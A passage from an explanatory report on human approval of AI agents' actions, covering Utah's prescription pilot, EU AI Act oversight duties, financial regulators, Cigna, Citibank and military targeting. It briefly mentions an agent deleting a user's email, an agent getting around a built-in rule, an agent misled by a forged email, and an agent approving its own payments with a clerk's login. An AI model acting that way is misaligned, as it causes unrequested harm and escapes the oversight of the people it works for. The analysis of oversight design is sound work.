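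The wider programme is growing before this pilot has shown whether unsupervised renewal is safe. The state's presentation mentions about 40 new proposals. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and start treatment, whereas Doctronic may only continue a treatment that a clinician chose. Each pilot has its own agreement and review, so Utah is expanding the programme deliberately. But a reviewer who compares a new proposal with the last one approved could still repeat NASA's mistake. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, who warns of "scope creep" and worries that suppliers can change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny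 than it first received.

An explicit decision can also leave out people who understand the risk. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied to the board that a physician was approving every renewal. This answered the immediate safety concern but left open who should decide when a physician's approval is no longer needed. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

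The benefits need evidence as well. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the benefit measurements for later phases. Until the state has those measurements, it can't judge how much risk to accept in exchange for faster renewals.

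### Telling a decision from drift

The payments company may have good reasons to stop reviewing small payments. This would be a decision if someone with authority over the company's risk agreed to it, knew how much the company could lose, and set terms for resuming the reviews. The following example is invented.

| Term | What the board agreed on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change | Payments under €500 to accounts the company has used for at least a year go out without approval |
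| Limit | Losses on these payments of up to €3,000 a year, within the overall €50,000 |
| Outcome data | Losses known 60 days after payment, plus 100 payments checked at random each month |
| Expiry | 30 April 2027, when approval becomes compulsory again unless the board renews the change |
| Wider scope | The board must approve any higher amount, newer accounts or a new version of the agent's model |
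| Tightening | Approval returns for the affected kind of payment after any fraud, including one that somebody stopped in time |

The expiry date matters because most people never delete a permission that is causing no trouble. When the saved rule expires, the software restores the approval gate without anyone having to act. Utah applies the same principle to its agreements, which last up to 12 months. The office can grant at most two one-year extensions and can end a pilot at any time.

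Random checks find common mistakes but usually miss rare ones. If one small payment in 1,000 is wrong, a monthly sample of 100 payments will contain no errors about 90% of the time. The company therefore also needs to hear from unpaid suppliers, and to wait long enough for their complaints before it counts a payment as correct.

Tightening approval after a near miss reverses the reasoning NASA applied to the O-rings. If a bank employee happens to stop a fraudulent payment, the company has lost nothing, but it has learned that its own checks failed. However, a strict rule can give clerks a reason to keep quiet about near misses, if they know that reporting one will bring back 100 approval requests a day. Restoring approval only for the affected kind of payment reduces that temptation, and the company can ask its bank to report stopped payments directly to the finance director.

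These terms would not be enough if renewal became a formality. NASA had written limits, detailed records and a formal review before each flight, but its reviewers kept comparing the latest damage with damage they had already accepted. At each renewal, the payments company's board should see how far current practice has moved from the original decision. Four increases of 25% would raise the €500 threshold to €1,221, but a board that saw only the latest proposal would think it was approving a modest rise from €977.

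## What do law and experience in insurance, finance and war show about human sign-off?

The payments company's board could decide which payments a clerk must approve. Other organisations have less choice, because the law requires a person to oversee some uses of AI. Insurers, banks and armed forces relied on human signatures long before AI agents existed, and some of their failures are well documented.

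### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Paying suppliers is not on the Act's high-risk list. But if the payments company also used an agent to screen job applicants, with a personnel officer approving each rejection, that agent would normally count as high-risk.

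The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires an agent's developer to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must match the agent's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build them into the agent or specify measures for the employer to carry out. The fourth paragraph lists five things the agent must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

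First, they must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The personnel officer might need to know that the agent misreads unusual careers. Second, they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a person can know about the bias and still click "approve". Third, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability or a rank.

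The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse the output. An officer who needed the head of sales to agree before overturning an applicant's rejection would hardly have this ability. The fifth is to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". If the officer stopped the agent halfway through sending 300 rejections, somebody would still have to find out which applicants had received one. Summer Yue had to run to her computer while an agent deleted her email because she had no stop control that worked from her phone.

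Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Only its fifth paragraph specifies a number of reviewers. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

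The employer also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisation chart and assume that it is enough, but a chart doesn't show whether the personnel officer has time to do the job.

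Organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if those logs are under their control. That is long enough to investigate most single mistakes but may be too short to reveal drift in approvals. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this December's approvals with last December's.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model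 inside an agent, so many agents' exemptions will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### Singapore's guidance and the bank regulators

Singapore has more detailed guidance on approvals, though it is not law. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for unusual ones, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users with different risk appetites may add their own limits to the organisation's. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting. If no reviewer is reachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the default should be refusal.

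The framework treats a low override rate and short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', since their oversight may be compromised. But this second check could flag a careful reviewer. If four clerks approve every request in six seconds, and a fifth takes two minutes over each and refuses one in 20, the fifth is probably the only one reading the requests.

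An IMDA case study shows how much a supplier's defaults matter. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, even though shell commands can do far more damage than most edits. Tencent partly compensates by requiring fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that type of command.

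Financial regulators are only starting to write rules for agents. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions must assign clear accountability for AI risks and that the guidelines start to take effect in October 2027. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that a supplier built or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a bank could not excuse a bad payment by blaming the agent's developer.

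MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, according to Tan's (2026) *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. In July, it published a white paper proposing SAFR, a framework for checking an agent's actions before they run and recording each decision. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future rules. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that companies have already applied the framework to routine payments within preset limits.

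American bank regulators have for now left AI agents out of their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced the revised guidance in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. The agencies intend to ask for information about such systems, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Until they do more, an American bank has to rely on its general duty to operate safely when deciding how closely a person should supervise an agent's payments.

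### Cigna's bulk denials

At Cigna, a large American health insurer, a required signature became a formality with no AI agent involved. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described the case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023). Many states expected a doctor to judge whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. When the two didn't match, the software put the claim in a batch for one of Cigna's doctors to deny.

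Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it helped to pay doctors faster. It also said that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That timing lowers the stakes, since a patient who faces an unexpected bill is better off than one who never gets the test. But Cigna's reply doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures added. The software could have denied the claims alone with the same result if its list of diagnoses was right, and a doctor who didn't open the file could not have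 noticed if the list was wrong for a particular patient.

The important decision was therefore what to put on the list. Whoever wrote the list determined the outcome of thousands of claims, much as a clerk does by granting a standing permission. Mistakes in such a list can also stay hidden. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would have been weak evidence that the denials were correct.

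California has since tried to require a real decision. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software only matches codes.

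SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, which is reasonable because some claims are simple. But real review is expensive. If each of those 300,000 claims had taken five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that employs three doctors for that workload has decided in advance that they will not read most of the files.

### Two people for one payment

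Finance has an older safeguard called dual control, in which one person enters a payment and another has to release it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2014), from the US Government Accountability Office, recommends dividing the authorising, processing, recording and reviewing of transactions among different people. The second person may notice an honest mistake. Dual control also makes fraud harder, because an employee who wants to steal needs an accomplice, and the accomplice might report the theft.

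Sign-off by a second person works less well when both people misunderstand the same thing. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. They needed to fill in three fields on the screen to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they filled in only one, and all three believed that was enough.

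The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it omitted the amount. The bank intended to pay some interest, so the warning looked normal. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank got a favourable ruling only on appeal in 2022. A fourth approver with the same screen and the same belief would probably have approved the payment too, but showing the total leaving the bank might have stopped the first approver from doing so.

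An agent can weaken dual control by replacing one of the two people involved. Suppose that at the payments company, the clerk used to enter payments and the finance director released them, but now the agent enters them and the clerk releases them. The log still shows a requester and an approver, but only one person has looked at each payment instead of two.

The protection against fraud is also weaker. An employee who requests a false payment risks dismissal and prison, but an agent faces neither. The more likely fraudster is an outsider who misleads the agent with a forged email, as in the Lindqvist case, and then needs only the clerk's approval. Adding a second agent as a checker would help less than it seems if it ran on the same model and read the same email.

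The company also has to decide who counts as the requester. If the clerk tells the agent to pay Lindqvist and then approves the payment, the same person has requested and approved it, whatever names the log contains. Whoever instructs the agent should count as the requester and be barred from approving the resulting action. When the agent works from a schedule, that rule should apply to anyone who wrote the schedule or can change the agent's settings.

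Human sign-off doesn't work if the agent can sign in as the approver. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, warned consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, because there were too few safeguards to ensure that the agents would act safely and follow instructions. Companies have a further reason to withhold login details, since an agent with the clerk's password could release its own payments. CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reports that Singapore is developing a common protocol that would let banks verify an agent and determine the limits of its authority. This could let a bank accept an agent's payment requests but refuse its approvals.

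The speed of AI agents makes it more important to separate the roles of entering and releasing payments. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". An agent that holds both roles could make far more false payments in an afternoon than two employees could, unless the company sets a limit.

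### Approving targets in the 2026 Iran war

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own military manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not cover software that only helps people choose targets. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

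The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made these duties a public issue. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children.

Why the school was hit remains disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab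 strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The public therefore can't tell who approved the strike, what that person saw, how old the information was, or what Maven contributed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier.

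Amodei may well be right that a human decides, but that leaves the main question open. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, an officer could have checked the target against its record and found a match, as the clerk would if a fraudster had altered Lindqvist's file.

The time officers spend on each target has been disputed before. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The approval logs could help settle the dispute, but outsiders have not had access to them in either war.

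### Who answers for an approved mistake?

The person who clicked "approve" is the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that responsibility for an automated system's failure often falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. She compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

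One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested to the operators that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. They did make mistakes, but the most important information on their control panel, whether the valve had closed, was misleading.

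The person who is blamed can also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers or counter their complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

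Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of justifying their decision to adopt a flawed algorithm. Green would require the institution to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that there is evidence its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

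The approval experiments support the first half of Green's argument. The second half depends on what officials would do without the requirement. Some might abandon a flawed system, but others might run it with no reviewer. A signature also leaves evidence. ProPublica could report that one Cigna doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month because Cigna's records connected denials to named doctors. If the software had issued the denials alone, ProPublica would have had no doctor's workload to report.

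A named approval can therefore create accountability, but only if the reviewer has the time, the knowledge and the power to refuse. M. Okafor, the clerk who approved the Lindqvist payment, had the authority to spend €8,400 but lacked the most important knowledge because the approval screen was poor. Okafor may also have lacked time, depending on how many other requests were waiting. And a clerk has little real power to refuse if the finance director complains about every late invoice. Okafor should be held accountable for not opening the invoice, but the people who designed the screen and set the workload bear more of the responsibility.

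Some philosophers would assign responsibility earlier still. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns can reveal harm too late. In their example, a research leader has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. They say she should plan in advance which rules and values it must follow and when it must consult her, then inspect the results and revise the rules. Approval gates would still be one part of this plan.

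In return, she owes those affected an explanation when something goes wrong, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". For example, a finance director who had taken every reasonable precaution would still owe an unpaid supplier an explanation.

They also distinguish four places where such oversight can fail, which are useful for working out who should explain what. Applied to the Lindqvist payment, their categories might look like this:

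| Type of failure | What might have happened | Who should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody wrote a rule about new bank details | Finance director |
| Translation | The rule existed, but nobody built it into the software | Whoever set up the agent |
| Compliance | The software contained the rule, but the agent got around it | The agent's supplier and whoever tested it |
| Inspection | Earlier payments had broken the rule, and nobody read the log | Whoever was responsible for auditing |

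The argument is philosophical, and people can write rules in advance as carelessly as they click to approve an action. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules beforehand blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who decided on each action. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that setting rules creates an illusion of control.

Responsibility may also extend beyond the company. Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers, the organisations that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects share the work of managing an agent's risks, and that none of them can ensure its safety alone. If the supplier's standard approval screen hid account numbers from all its customers, the supplier should explain why. But the payments company chose that screen, and its board set the €50,000 limit. The board can't leave the €8,400 loss for a clerk to explain when the clerk had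 never been told how much of that limit a single approval could use up.
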